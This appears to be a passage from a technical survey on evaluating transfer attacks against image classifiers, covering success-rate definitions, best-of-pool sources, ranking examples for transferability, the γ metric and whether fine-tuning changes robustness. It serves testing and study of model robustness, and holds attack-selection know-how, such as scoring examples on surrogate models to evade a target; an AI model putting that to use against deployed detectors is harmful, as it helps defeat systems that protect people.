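On eye images, switching from a randomly initialised source to one pre-trained on ImageNet lowered the target's AUC under attack by 0.80 when the architectures matched and by 0.62 when they differed. Most of the advantage therefore remained when the source and target had no weights in common. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that shared starting weights are probably not the only cause of the advantage, and that models also retain similar features from ImageNet.

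In the other two tasks, by contrast, the advantage shrank from 0.24 to 0.09 for chests and disappeared for tissue when the architectures differed. Inherited weights could explain this, but so could a closer resemblance between models with the same architecture. Small differences may be unreliable because there were so few models of each kind.

The tissue results also show that the choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Attacks did more damage between two randomly initialised models than between two pre-trained ones, so pre-training appears to protect the target. But when the target is a pre-trained model of the same architecture, a pre-trained source does more damage than a random one (0.61 compared with 0.71). An owner deciding whether to use ImageNet weights needs the first comparison, while a tester checking whether similar weights help the attacker needs the second, because it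 holds the target fixed.

### The best source in a pool

An attacker with many possible sources may do better than the average source. Averaged over all 59 possible sources, AutoAttack fooled Mamede and colleagues' detectors 7.21% of the time, and CW-EOT fooled them 19.52% of the time. They also calculated a best-of-pool rate, which they call an "oracle". It counts an image as a success if at least one altered version, from any source in the pool and either attack, fools the target.

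When the pool contained every detector except the target, the average best-of-pool rate was 96.37%. It was still 64.48% in a stricter version that excluded sources with the target's backbone and sources whose training set contained all the target's deepfake types. CW-EOT alone reached 62.59%, and AutoAttack alone reached 29.71%.

The jump from 19.52% to 64.48% comes largely from the number of attempts. The strict pool contains 30 sources for most targets and 40 for those trained on all kinds of deepfake. With two attacks, that makes 60 to 80 altered versions of each image. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would work for

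1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

of the images. Real attempts are not independent, because an image that resists one source often resists others, but the example shows how weak sources can produce a high combined rate.

The strict rate is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these images by sending one version of each. Reaching it would require knowing in advance which version works on the target. An attacker who can query the detector could find out by trying the versions in turn, but the attack would then depend on queries, and the owner may notice dozens of near-identical uploads. A better attack or another source could do more damage, so the strict rate does not cap the detector's overall vulnerability.

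Half of the sources in the strict pool have the target's kind of pre-training, so 64.48% also does not measure what an attacker could do with wholly unrelated models. The larger pool adds the excluded sources but also allows many more attempts, so the difference between 64.48% and 96.37% does not cleanly measure how much those sources help.

An attacker's benefit from this advantage depends on how well they can choose a source model. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) tested 48 ImageNet classifiers, excluding sources with an architecture similar to the target's. Their score is 1 if a transferred attack needs as small a change to the image as a white-box attack, 0 if it needs as large a change as an attack that uses only queries, and negative if it needs a larger change than that.

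| How the attacker picks the source for each image | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| By how well its perturbation works on the attacker's other models | 0.38 |
| The same test, plus 200 queries to find models similar to the target | 0.40 |
| Perfect choice | 0.52 |

These scores are for the strongest of three attacks. The attacker's choice achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement over a random choice, mostly without querying the target to make it. The scores assume that the attacker can find the smallest successful change along each direction, which in practice takes a few more queries. Maho and colleagues also found that the best source varies from image to image, so an attacker who uses the same source for every image loses some of the advantage.

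These classifiers all shared ImageNet's labels, and the study did not involve fine-tuning, so the four-fifths figure may not apply to Mamede and colleagues' detectors. Still, the result suggests that the average over all sources understates the danger from a competent attacker. Choosing the source with a rule fixed in advance and testing that choice on new images would give a more realistic figure.

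Best-of-pool rates also need a fair control. If a tester compares one attack from the target's own source with the best of 60 attacks from unrelated models, the unrelated models may show a higher success rate simply because the tester tried more of their attacks. To measure the effect of inheritance, the tester can build two pools of the same size with the same attacks, replace one unrelated model with the true source in one of them, and compare the results.

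## Counting successes: which rate to report

Researchers use "attack success rate", "fooling rate" and "transfer rate" for several different calculations, so one set of results can yield five different percentages.

Suppose a tester attacks a fine-tuned target with altered versions of 1,000 images. The target classified 900 of the originals correctly. The altered versions of 800 images fool the source, meaning that the source gets the original right and the altered version wrong. The target gets 300 of the altered versions wrong. Of these 300, 220 are versions of images the target had classified correctly, and 260 also fooled the source.

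| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | The target's errors / all images | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| New errors | New errors / images the target had right | 220/900 = 24.4% |
| Conditional transfer | The target's errors on images that fooled the source / images that fooled the source | 260/800 = 32.5% |
| Joint transfer | Images that fooled the source and that the target also got wrong / all images | 260/1,000 = 26% |
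| Decline ratio | (Clean accuracy − adversarial accuracy) / clean accuracy | (90% − 70%)/90% = 22.2% |

### What each rate measures

Total error is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, so it includes errors the model already made before the attack (80 of the 300 in the invented case). It matters most to someone who relies on the system's answers during an attack and doesn't care why they are wrong. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used it as the attack success rate in a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, and Zheng and colleagues counted errors the same way.

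The new-error rate leaves those out and measures how often the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Many papers call this the attack success rate too, including the 2018 teacher-student study and Mamede and colleagues' work on deepfakes. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024), a study of model stealing, attacks only images "correctly classified by the attacked model", but "attacked model" could mean either the stolen copy or the original.

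Conditional transfer describes an attacker who tries each example on the source and sends the target only those that fool it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* uses this measure for that reason, and Gu and colleagues call it the fooling rate. It can make a weak attack look strong. If only ten of 1,000 examples fool the source and nine of those fool the target, the rate is 90%. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) avoids the problem by also reporting the target's plain error rate.

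The joint transfer rate for that weak attack would be under 1%. *TRS* (2021) defines a strict version, in which both models must classify the original correctly and the altered image wrongly. In the invented case, this rate would be between 18% and 22%, depending on how many of the target's 80 old errors are among the 260. *LOTOS* (2024) and later *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) object that a joint rate mixes transfer with the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the source. The choice of rate matters little when an attack fools its source almost every time, because the two denominators are nearly equal.

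The decline ratio comes from Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, and is the share of its accuracy that a model loses under attack. It is slightly lower than the new-error rate here because the attack accidentally corrected 20 of the target's 100 original mistakes:

(220 − 20)/900 = 22.2%

The decline ratio cannot exceed the new-error rate, and the two are equal if the attack corrects no misclassified images. Readers can calculate the decline ratio from two published accuracies, without results for each image.

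When the source and target have different labels, "fooling the source" may have no clear meaning, for example in a feature-space attack. The tester would then need to invent a threshold for success on the source before calculating either transfer rate. The other three rates need only the target's outputs.

A paper's wording and its formula can define the rate differently. Gu and colleagues' glossary defines the fooling rate as the share of images that the target misclassifies, which is 30% in the invented case, but their formula gives 32.5%. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) require both models to classify the original image correctly, but their formula counts every error by the target. They appear to have followed the text, because the highest rate they report in one test on handwritten Japanese characters is 4.69%, although the target misclassifies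 8.85% of unaltered images.

### When clean accuracies differ

When an independent control is much less accurate than the fine-tuned target, the choice of rate can reverse the result. Suppose the control classifies only 600 of the same 1,000 originals correctly. Under attack, it makes 430 errors. Of these, 30 are new, and 344 are on images that also fooled the source.

| Rate | Fine-tuned target | Independent control |
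|---|---|---|
| Total error | 30% | 43% |
| New errors | 24.4% | 5% |
| Conditional transfer | 32.5% | 43% |
| Joint transfer | 26% | 34.4% |
| Decline ratio | 22.2% | 5% |

The attack makes the fine-tuned target misclassify nearly a quarter of the images it had classified correctly, compared with a twentieth for the control. But total error and both transfer rates make the control look more vulnerable, because they count the 400 mistakes it made without the attack as successes for the attacker. Excluding the images that each target already misclassified would fix the transfer rates.

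Something similar probably happens in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Examples crafted on a ResNet-50 with a basic iterative attack gave a total error of 39.7% for an adversarially trained model and 36.5% for an undefended VGG-16. Much of the 39.7% is probably error that would occur without an attack, since adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy, so the slightly higher total doesn't show that the defended model is easier to fool. With GRA, a much stronger attack, the VGG-16's error rose by 48 percentage points and the defended model's by only 10.

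Zhang, Sang and colleagues introduced the decline ratio, which divides the drop in accuracy under attack by the accuracy before it, to account for differences in starting accuracy. Under a direct attack, two of their models trained from scratch had similar adversarial accuracy, 55.96% on flowers and 53.45% on the NICO image dataset. Before the attack, the flower model's accuracy was 61.29% and the NICO model's was 81.29%, so their decline ratios were 8.69% and 34.24%.

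Neither the decline ratio nor the new-error rate makes the comparison completely fair. The 600 images that the weaker model gets right are probably the easier ones, and these may also be harder to attack. A tester comparing two targets should therefore also calculate the new-error rate on only the images that both classified correctly.

### Targeted and untargeted success

For a targeted attack, only errors with the attacker's chosen label count. If 60 of the 300 errors in the invented case have that label, targeted success is 6% of all images. The tester should leave out images that really belong to the chosen class and check how often the target model gives that label under random noise, as Minagi and colleagues did for melanoma.

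Targeted success can also be measured conditionally. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* considers only the examples that the source classifies as the chosen label and reports the share that the target also classifies that way. For attacks that rarely succeed, Gu and colleagues describe a finer measure, the chosen label's rank among all the target's labels. An attack that raises the label from 500th place to second has a targeted success rate of zero, but the rank shows that it came close.

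Some authors use "targeted" differently. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, call a transfer targeted when both models give the same wrong label, whether or not anyone chose it. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) counts an example as transferable only if the two models agree on both the original and the altered image. If the source labels an altered picture of a dog "cat" and the target labels it "fox", the example meets neither definition, even though an attacker who only wanted the target to mislabel the picture has succeeded.

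### Why an average doesn't predict one example

An average success rate of 30% can arise in different ways. Every example might fool 30% of the possible target models, or 30% of the examples might fool all of those models while the rest fool none. An attacker with a single attempt has a 30% chance of success in the first case, but in the second could succeed every time by picking an example that fools all the models.

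Katzir and Elovici argue that attackers cannot make this choice reliably. They trained a source model and 100 target models on MNIST digits, using the same architecture and data and varying only the random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and counted how many targets each example fooled. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets, and very few images reached 80%. For CIFAR-10 networks, the average was 36%.

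Katzir and Elovici also crafted matching examples on two CIFAR-10 source models that differed only in their random start. The two sets of examples had the same outcome on the targets 80% of the time, but mainly because so many examples failed. When they excluded examples that had fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. They conclude that transferred attacks are a poor tool for anyone who can't risk failure. A person trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for example, would not accept even a 20% chance of detection.

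Their choice of attack probably made transfer look less reliable than it can be. It produced examples just across the source's label boundary, where a small difference in the target's boundary can make the attack fail. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had already found that examples transfer more often when the source misclassifies them by a wide margin.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a reply that shares an author with the original study, showed that an attacker can often pick good examples without querying the target. The attacker crafts the examples on one model and scores each on three others:

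S(x′) = ⅓·Σ (1 − pⱼ(y | x′)), summed over the three models j

Here pⱼ(y | x′) is the probability that model j assigns to the correct label y. A high score means that all three models assign the correct label a low probability when given the altered image. The attacker sends the target only the examples with the highest scores. "Transferability at k" is the share of the top k examples that fool the target.

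In one ImageNet test with a ResNet18 source and a Swin transformer target, 19.6% of all examples transferred, compared with 74.8% of the top-ranked 20% and 95.1% of the top-ranked 5%. Levy and colleagues had removed images that were misclassified before the attack, so the high rates among top-ranked examples don't simply reflect the target's ordinary mistakes. The method did worse on road signs, partly because fewer examples transferred at all. With a ResNet18 source and a vision transformer target, only 1.3% did, so even with a perfect ranking, only 26.3% of the top 5% would have transferred.

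Ranking helped less when the attacker could choose only among perturbations of one particular image. That may be because, in Katzir and Elovici's digits, the share of targets fooled varied much less between perturbations of the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) than across all the examples (0.18). Someone who can choose which of many images to send therefore has a large advantage over someone who must get past a face scanner with their own face. Even a 95% success rate falls short of the certainty that Katzir and Elovici's attacker wants, but it makes the attack far more dangerous than one would expect from the average of 19.6%.

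Neither study attacks a fine-tuned model from its own public source. The models in Katzir and Elovici's main tests have different starting weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its source's weights, so transfer to it may be easier to predict. Levy and colleagues' results on chest X-rays offer some support for this. Their models were fine-tuned from public ImageNet models, so a source and target with the same architecture probably had the same starting weights. The average success rate between such pairs was 47% for the vision transformer and 85% to 99% for the other four architectures, compared with 22% to 45% between different architectures. The shared architecture may explain part of the difference. At 99%, almost every example works, so there is little left to predict.

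*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* cites Katzir and Elovici's result as a reason to test under realistic conditions, including attackers for whom a failed attempt has serious consequences. For such an attacker, a tester can report the success rate of the top-ranked examples alongside the average success rate. The ranking must not use the target's answers, and the extra models must have been trained for the target's task.

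### What a report must state

The six counts in the invented case (1,000, 900, 800, 300, 220 and 260) are enough to calculate all five rates, so the simplest safeguard is to publish them. A reader also needs to know:

- The denominator of the headline rate, and whether the attack was targeted.
- The perturbation budget and the scale of the inputs. Zhang, Sang and colleagues used ε = 0.5. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, that would be enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, but from 0 to 255 it is half an intensity step. Their models' remaining accuracy points to the second.
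- The attack, its step size and its number of steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues used ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, all at 16/255. When they ran published attacks under common settings, some did no better than older baselines.
- Which models an average includes. The averages in that benchmark include the ResNet-50 source itself, which the basic iterative attack fooled 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%. FGSM's published lead is 2.6 percentage points, but without the source it is 7.0.
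- How many times the tester trained each model, and whether the result is an average or the best run.
- The spread between training runs, separately from the uncertainty due to the choice of images.

The last two items can change the conclusion. With 900 images, the new-error rate of 24.4% has a 95% margin of about ±2.8 points, but that margin accounts only for the choice of images. Suppose the tester fine-tunes four more targets from the same source, changing only the random initialization of the head and the order of the training data, and finds rates of 15%, 20%, 28% and 35%. The average over the five runs is still about 24%, but its margin is about ±9.5 points. A five-point gap between the fine-tuned model and its control could look convincing with one run of each and still be due to chance.

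## Comparing the transferred attack with a direct one

The success rate of a transferred attack depends partly on how vulnerable the target is to attacks in general. Suppose an independent control and a fine-tuned model both classify every ordinary image correctly, and the same transferred attack cuts both to 60% accuracy. A direct attack, computed on each target's own weights, cuts the control to 20% and the fine-tuned model to 55%. The transferred attack therefore causes half as many errors as the direct one on the control (40 compared with 80 per 100 images), and 89% as many on the fine-tuned model (40 compared with 45). This makes the source a much better substitute for the fine-tuned model's weights than for the control's, even though the transferred attack has the same success rate on both.

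An owner who wants to know how many altered images the fine-tuned model would misclassify still needs the transferred attack's raw success rate. Comparing that rate with a direct attack's shows how much success an attacker loses by having access only to the source model.

### The γ metric

Zhang and colleagues needed such a comparison in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* because their fine-tuned digit classifiers resisted direct FGSM attacks better than their independent ones. They thought it unfair to compare the two kinds of model on raw adversarial accuracy, and proposed

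γ = (a_b − a_w)/a_w

The formula is γ = a_b/a_w − 1, where a_b is the target's adversarial accuracy under the transferred ("black-box") attack and a_w is its adversarial accuracy under the direct white-box attack. A lower γ means the examples transfer better. γ is 0 if the two attacks do equal damage, 1 if the target keeps twice as much accuracy under the transferred attack, and negative if the transferred attack does more damage.

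Targets that were fine-tuned from the source model or shared its initialisation usually had a lower γ than independent targets. For the USPS classifier fine-tuned from an MNIST model, γ fell below 0 at ε = 0.125. The transferred attack left this classifier with 17.53% accuracy, and because γ was negative, the direct attack must have left it with more.

The exception was the task with SVHN as the source's data and SynDigits as the target's, where γ was higher for the commonly initialised target than for the independent one. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that at large budgets the transferred attack reduced the accuracy of commonly initialised targets more. Both results can hold at the same budget only if the direct attack also did more damage to the commonly initialised target, and by a larger factor than the transferred attack did. The higher γ may therefore reflect the target's fragility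 under direct attack rather than a source that was useless to the attacker.

### What happens when the direct attack improves

γ depends on which direct attack the tester chooses, even if the transferred attack stays the same. The accuracies in the table are invented and are given as shares of the images that each target classifies correctly without an attack. The last column shows a simple alternative to γ, the errors under the transferred attack divided by the errors under the direct one.

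| Target | Direct attack | a_w | a_b | γ | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Weak | 40% | 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| Fine-tuned | Weak | 70% | 50% | −0.29 | 167% |
| Control | Strong | 1% | 80% | 79 | 20% |
| Fine-tuned | Strong | 1% | 50% | 49 | 51% |

When the direct attack is weak, the fine-tuned model's γ makes access to the source look more dangerous than full access to the target. When the direct attack is strong, γ jumps to 49, which looks like very poor transfer, although the transferred examples still fool the model half the time. The ratio of errors also changes, but it remains easy to interpret. The transferred attack causes about half as many errors as the strong direct attack on the fine-tuned model, and a fifth as many on the control.

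When a_w is close to zero, a handful of images can reverse the ranking. If the strong attack left the fine-tuned model with 0.5% accuracy instead of 1%, its γ would rise from 49 to 99 and exceed the control's 79. In a test with 1,000 images, that is a difference of five images, and it doesn't reflect any change in transfer. The ratio of errors would fall only from 51% to 50%.

γ is undefined when a_w is exactly zero, which happens with ordinary models. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch and another by fine-tuning all the layers of a CIFAR-100 model. They attacked both directly and with examples crafted on a DenseNet trained separately on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 0.0625 on a −1 to 1 scale, or about eight intensity levels.

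| CIFAR-10 classifier | No attack | Transferred FGSM | Direct FGSM | Transferred PGD | Direct PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 92.5% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 92.6% | 35.0% | 18.5% | 14.9% | 0.0% |

With FGSM, γ is 0.74 for the first model and 0.89 for the second. With PGD, γ is undefined for both. If the printed 0.0% is a rounded value below 0.05%, γ could be any number above 250. The ratio of errors can still be calculated. Counting only the accuracy that each attack removes, the transferred PGD examples did 86% as much damage as the direct ones to the model trained from scratch, and 84% as much to the fine-tuned model. The transferred attacks did not come from the fine-tuned model's own source, so the similar figures don't show whether it inherited that source's vulnerabilities.

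The opposite problem appears at very small budgets, where neither attack causes many errors. If a target keeps 99.5% accuracy under the transferred attack and 99% under the direct one, γ is about 0.005, which looks like nearly perfect transfer. The ratio of errors is 50%, but it is also unreliable because it is based on so few errors. A tester should therefore use several budgets and report both accuracies at each one, so that readers can see when a ratio is based on too few errors.

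### Why a negative γ is a warning

Someone with full access to the target can also download the public source model and use adversarial examples made on it. The best direct attack can therefore never do worse than the transferred one, so a negative γ means that the tester's direct attack was not the best available.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this pattern among the signs that a model's gradients are misleading the attack. Other signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and random search that succeeds where gradients fail. They examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks designed to get round the problem. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False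 Sense of Security*, warn that a model can show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients.

Nobody designed the USPS classifier to hide its gradients, and a simpler explanation is that the direct attack on it was crude. At ε = 0.125, FGSM's single step is probably too long for the gradient at the starting point to be a reliable guide. The results of Davchev and colleagues show how easily a crude direct attack can make γ negative. Direct FGSM reduced the accuracy of their classifier trained from scratch to 20.0%, while PGD examples from the DenseNet reduced it to 12.6%. The formula then gives γ = −0.37 for a model that inherited no weights.

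The remedy is to include the transferred examples in the direct attack and count an image as fooled if either version works. Suppose the weak attack in the invented case fools the fine-tuned model on 30 of 100 images and the transferred attack fools it on 50, with 25 images in common. Together they fool it on 55, so the corrected a_w is 45%. γ becomes 0.11 instead of −0.29, and the ratio of errors falls from 167% to 91%. A stronger direct attack would lower the ratio further, so 91% is an upper limit on how well the source replaces the target's weights.

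### Does fine-tuning make a model more robust?

Because γ divides by a_w, its value depends on how fine-tuning changes a model's resistance to direct attacks, and published studies disagree on whether fine-tuning raises or lowers it. In the 2020 study, fine-tuning raised adversarial accuracy under direct FGSM on all five tasks. At ε = 0.125, the MNIST classifier trained from scratch on 600 images had an adversarial accuracy of 50.86%, compared with 84.96% for the one fine-tuned from SVHN.

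*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* reports the opposite. Zhang, Sang and colleagues compared ResNet-18 models trained from scratch with models fine-tuned from ImageNet on seven datasets, including "Alphabet", a set of printed letters they made. In the table, the number before each arrow is the adversarial accuracy of the model trained from scratch, and the number after it is that of the fully fine-tuned model. The attack budget is 0.5, probably half an intensity level.

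| Dataset | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 38.2% → 26.3% | 40.2% → 15.7% | 5.6% → 1.0% |
| NICO | 51.9% → 39.0% | 53.5% → 28.3% | 13.1% → 5.6% |
| Flowers | 55.2% → 39.0% | 56.0% → 27.9% | 3.5% → 11.4% |
| Cars | 52.2% → 25.1% | 53.6% → 18.6% | 3.5% → 2.5% |
| Food | 28.9% → 12.2% | 28.2% → 22.3% | 2.5% → 0.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 63.1% → 24.5% | 57.3% → 1.3% | 18.6% → 0.4% |
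| Alphabet | 99.9% → 75.8% | 99.9% → 2.9% | 99.7% → 0.0% |

They also ran FGSM and PGD at four times this budget. Altogether, fine-tuning lowered adversarial accuracy in 33 of 35 comparisons. The exceptions were the Flowers model under AutoAttack, where accuracy rose, and the Food model under FGSM at the larger budget, where it rose slightly. They write, however, that fine-tuning lowered accuracy under every criterion.

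If a tester's models behave like these, γ can hide a large difference in exposure. CIFAR10 accuracy under PGD was 57.3% for the model trained from scratch and 1.3% for the fine-tuned one. If a transferred attack left them with 80% and 50% accuracy, respectively, the fine-tuned model would be easier to fool with the transferred attack, but its γ would be about 36, compared with 0.4 for the other. Dividing by a_w would then make the fine-tuned model look far less exposed to its source, whereas in the 2020 study it made the fine-tuned models look more exposed.

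The choice of attack cannot explain why the results point in opposite directions. The 2020 study used only FGSM, but the fine-tuned models were weaker under FGSM too on all seven datasets in the table.

The choice of attack affects the size of the robustness gap between fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned Alphabet models keep 75.8% accuracy under FGSM and 2.9% under PGD, so a one-step attack can make a fine-tuned model look much more robust than it is. The PGD results, in turn, overstate the robustness of models trained from scratch. On Pets, such a model keeps 40.2% accuracy under PGD but 5.6% under AutoAttack at the same stated budget. Under AutoAttack, most of the gap disappears on Pets, NICO, Cars and Food because both kinds of model do badly. On CIFAR10 and Alphabet, the models trained from scratch are still clearly more robust.

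The PGD attack was probably too short. Each of its ten steps was an eighth of the budget, so a pixel that changed direction more than once could not reach the limit. FGSM did more damage than PGD to the models trained from scratch on five of the seven datasets, though never by much more than two percentage points. On the fine-tuned Food model it did ten points more damage, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues describe.

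The independent models of 2020 were trained on very few images, which may have made them unusually fragile. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the SVHN-to-MNIST task with ε = 16/255. With 50 MNIST images, the model trained from scratch reached 91.59% ordinary accuracy and 71.45% adversarial accuracy, the latter 14.04 points below the fine-tuned model's. As the number of images increased to 500, the model trained from scratch improved, while the fine-tuned one hardly changed. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore came from making up for missing data.

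Davchev and colleagues' results fit this. On CIFAR-10, which has a much larger training set, fine-tuning changed adversarial accuracy under FGSM only from 20.0% to 18.5%. But fine-tuning does not always improve robustness when data is scarce. The Pets model trained from scratch evidently lacked data too, since it reached only 60.62% ordinary accuracy, compared with 89.78% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model was still less robust than the one trained from scratch.

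Both studies found that a source closer to the target's task gives a more robust model. In the 2020 study, most of the sources had learned the same ten digits as the target, and USPS gave a more robust MNIST model than SVHN did. In the later study, which used ImageNet as the source for everything from cars to printed letters, Zhang, Sang and colleagues measured how far each dataset's features lay from ImageNet's. The share of accuracy lost under attack tended to rise with this distance, reaching almost 100% for the most distant datasets.

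The most informative contrast is between MNIST and Alphabet. Both tasks involve simple characters, and both studies used FGSM attacks. Fine-tuning from other digits made the MNIST model more robust, while fine-tuning from ImageNet made the Alphabet model less robust. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in budget, architecture and amount of data.

Other properties of the source matter besides similarity. Zhang, Sang and colleagues fine-tuned models from two sources, CIFAR10 and a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, each with 50,000 pictures in ten classes. CIFAR10's tiny pictures look less like the photographs in Pets and NICO, and the models fine-tuned from it had lower ordinary accuracy. But they were more robust, with adversarial accuracy of 26.5% on Pets and 47.7% on NICO, compared with 17.0% and 41.7% for the models from ImageNet. The researchers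 attribute this to the richer content of the ImageNet pictures, which gives a model more fragile patterns to learn. All four fine-tuned models were still less robust than those trained from scratch.

Network size does not seem to explain the dispute. The benefit in the 2020 study remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the five-layer network with a 28-layer one. In the later study, average adversarial accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 16.71% with the smallest network to 29.64% with the largest, but no comparable averages were published for the larger networks trained from scratch.

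Robustness also changes during fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) followed 231 vision transformers, pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and attacked them repeatedly during training with 15 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, adversarial accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 updates and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 updates. The early rise is unsurprising, since a model with a new, untrained head gets almost everything wrong even without an attack. The later fall shows that the model was losing robustness while its ordinary accuracy held up.

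If a transferred attack left such a model with 50% accuracy throughout training, γ would be 1 at the peak and 4 at the end. Training for longer would appear to make the source less useful to attackers, even though the transferred attack worked just as well.

Li and colleagues' main comparison included no models trained from scratch, so it cannot settle whether fine-tuning helps or harms overall. The same is true of *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, in which John and Behmanush (2026) found that the most robust of three fine-tuned networks depended on the dataset. Short training may partly explain the 2020 results, since Zhang and colleagues stopped when accuracy had not improved for 50 passes, which is only about 250 updates with 600 images and batches of 128.

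Their own explanation was that fine-tuning makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the input. In their fine-tuned model, the gradients of the loss were mostly small, and successful adversarial examples tended to come from images with large gradients. However, the gradient also shrinks as a model becomes more confident. Other things being equal, it is about 100 times smaller when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 99.9% than when it assigns 90%. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so shrinking every value equally doesn't change the attack. Small gradients are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

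The best-supported explanation is that the source determines the direction of the effect, and that scarce data added to the benefit in the 2020 experiments. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the same target from a near and a distant source, with small and large training sets, and attack every model with AutoAttack. Until then, a tester should measure a_w for each model and not assume that fine-tuning has raised or lowered it.

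### Comparing losses and directions

Adversarial accuracy measures only whether the answer is wrong. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed two scores that use the size and direction of the change in the model's outputs. The survey by Gu and colleagues includes both scores among its measures of transferability, but not γ.

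For an image x, let δ_S be the perturbation computed on the source and δ_T the one computed on the target, with the same budget. The score for size is

α₁(x) = ℓ(f_T(x), f_T(x + δ_S)) / ℓ(f_T(x), f_T(x + δ_T))

Here f_T is the target, and ℓ measures how far the attack moves its outputs. A tester averages the score over all images. A value of 1 means the transferred attack moves the outputs as far as the direct one does, so a high α₁ means good transfer. For γ, by contrast, a low value means good transfer.

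α₁ is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only if δ_T is the best possible direct attack, though Liang and colleagues state that it always does. With an ordinary attack such as PGD, α₁ can exceed 1 for the same reason that γ can be negative. α₁ measures how far the outputs move, so their description of it as how often an attack transfers is misleading. For example, if ℓ is the usual classification loss, the transferred attack might reduce the correct label's probability from almost 1 to one in a thousand, while the direct attack reduces it to one in a million. Both attacks succeed, but the losses are about 6.9 and 13.8, so α₁ is only 0.5.

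The score for direction asks whether the attack moves the two models' outputs in a consistently related way:

α₂ = ‖average over x of u(x)·v(x)ᵀ‖_F

The unit vector u(x) is the direction in which the source's perturbation moves the source's outputs, and the unit vector v(x) is the direction in which the same perturbation moves the target's outputs. Their product is a matrix with one row for each source output and one column for each target output. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the average matrix. The models therefore don't need the same labels, or even the same number of labels.

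Three small cases with two images and two outputs show what the score rewards.

| Source's outputs move | Target's outputs move | α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 0) | (0, 1), then (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0), then (1, 0) | (0, 1), then (0, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 0), then (0, 1) | (1, 0), then (0, 1) | 0.71 |

In the top row, the target moves differently from the source but in the same way each time, so the score is 1. In the middle row, the target's two movements are opposite and cancel out. In the bottom row, the target behaves exactly like the source but scores only 0.71, which is a drawback of this measure. If an attack spread its effects evenly over ten perpendicular directions, even a perfect copy of the source would score 1/√10, or about 0.32. A tester should therefore calculate the source's score against itself as a reference point.

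Liang and colleagues designed the scores to predict which pre-trained model would adapt best to a new task. They proved that, for small perturbations, a linear layer can bring the two models' gradients close together if more general versions of the scores are high. They then trained five networks on CIFAR10, adapted each to STL10, and compared them with a ResNet18 trained on STL10 alone.

| Network trained on CIFAR10 | Accuracy after adapting to STL10 | α₁ | α₂ |
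|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.30% | 0.346 | 0.189 |
| LeNet | 45.65% | 0.324 | 0.215 |
| AlexNet | 55.09% | 0.337 | 0.205 |
| ResNet18 | 76.60% | 0.538 | 0.244 |
| ResNet50 | 77.92% | 0.614 | 0.234 |

The two ResNets adapted best and had the highest scores, but α₁ does not separate the other three networks, whose accuracies range from 28% to 55%. The scores are also weak evidence about attacks on fine-tuned models. Liang and colleagues crafted the examples on the STL10 model and applied them to the CIFAR10 networks, whereas an attack from the source would go in the opposite direction. The STL10 model also had not inherited weights from any of those networks.

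A test on artificial data comes closer to fine-tuning, because each source was made by adding random changes of varying size to the weights of a small trained network. The scores were similar in both directions, but this doesn't show that the direction is unimportant in a large network.

They also computed α₁ between text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a public language model. For examples crafted on a film-review classifier, α₁ was 0.743 on another film-review classifier but 0.028 on one trained on fake news. Models fine-tuned from the same model can therefore respond very differently to the same attack.

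### Comparing derived and independent models

The conferrability score of Lukas and colleagues, S·(1 − R), does not use a direct attack. It rises with the share of source-derived models that an example fools (S) and falls with the share of independent models that it fools (R). In the invented table of weak and strong direct attacks, the transferred attack fools the fine-tuned model on 50% of images and the control on 20%. Treating each rate as a share of models gives a score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, whichever direct attack the tester uses.

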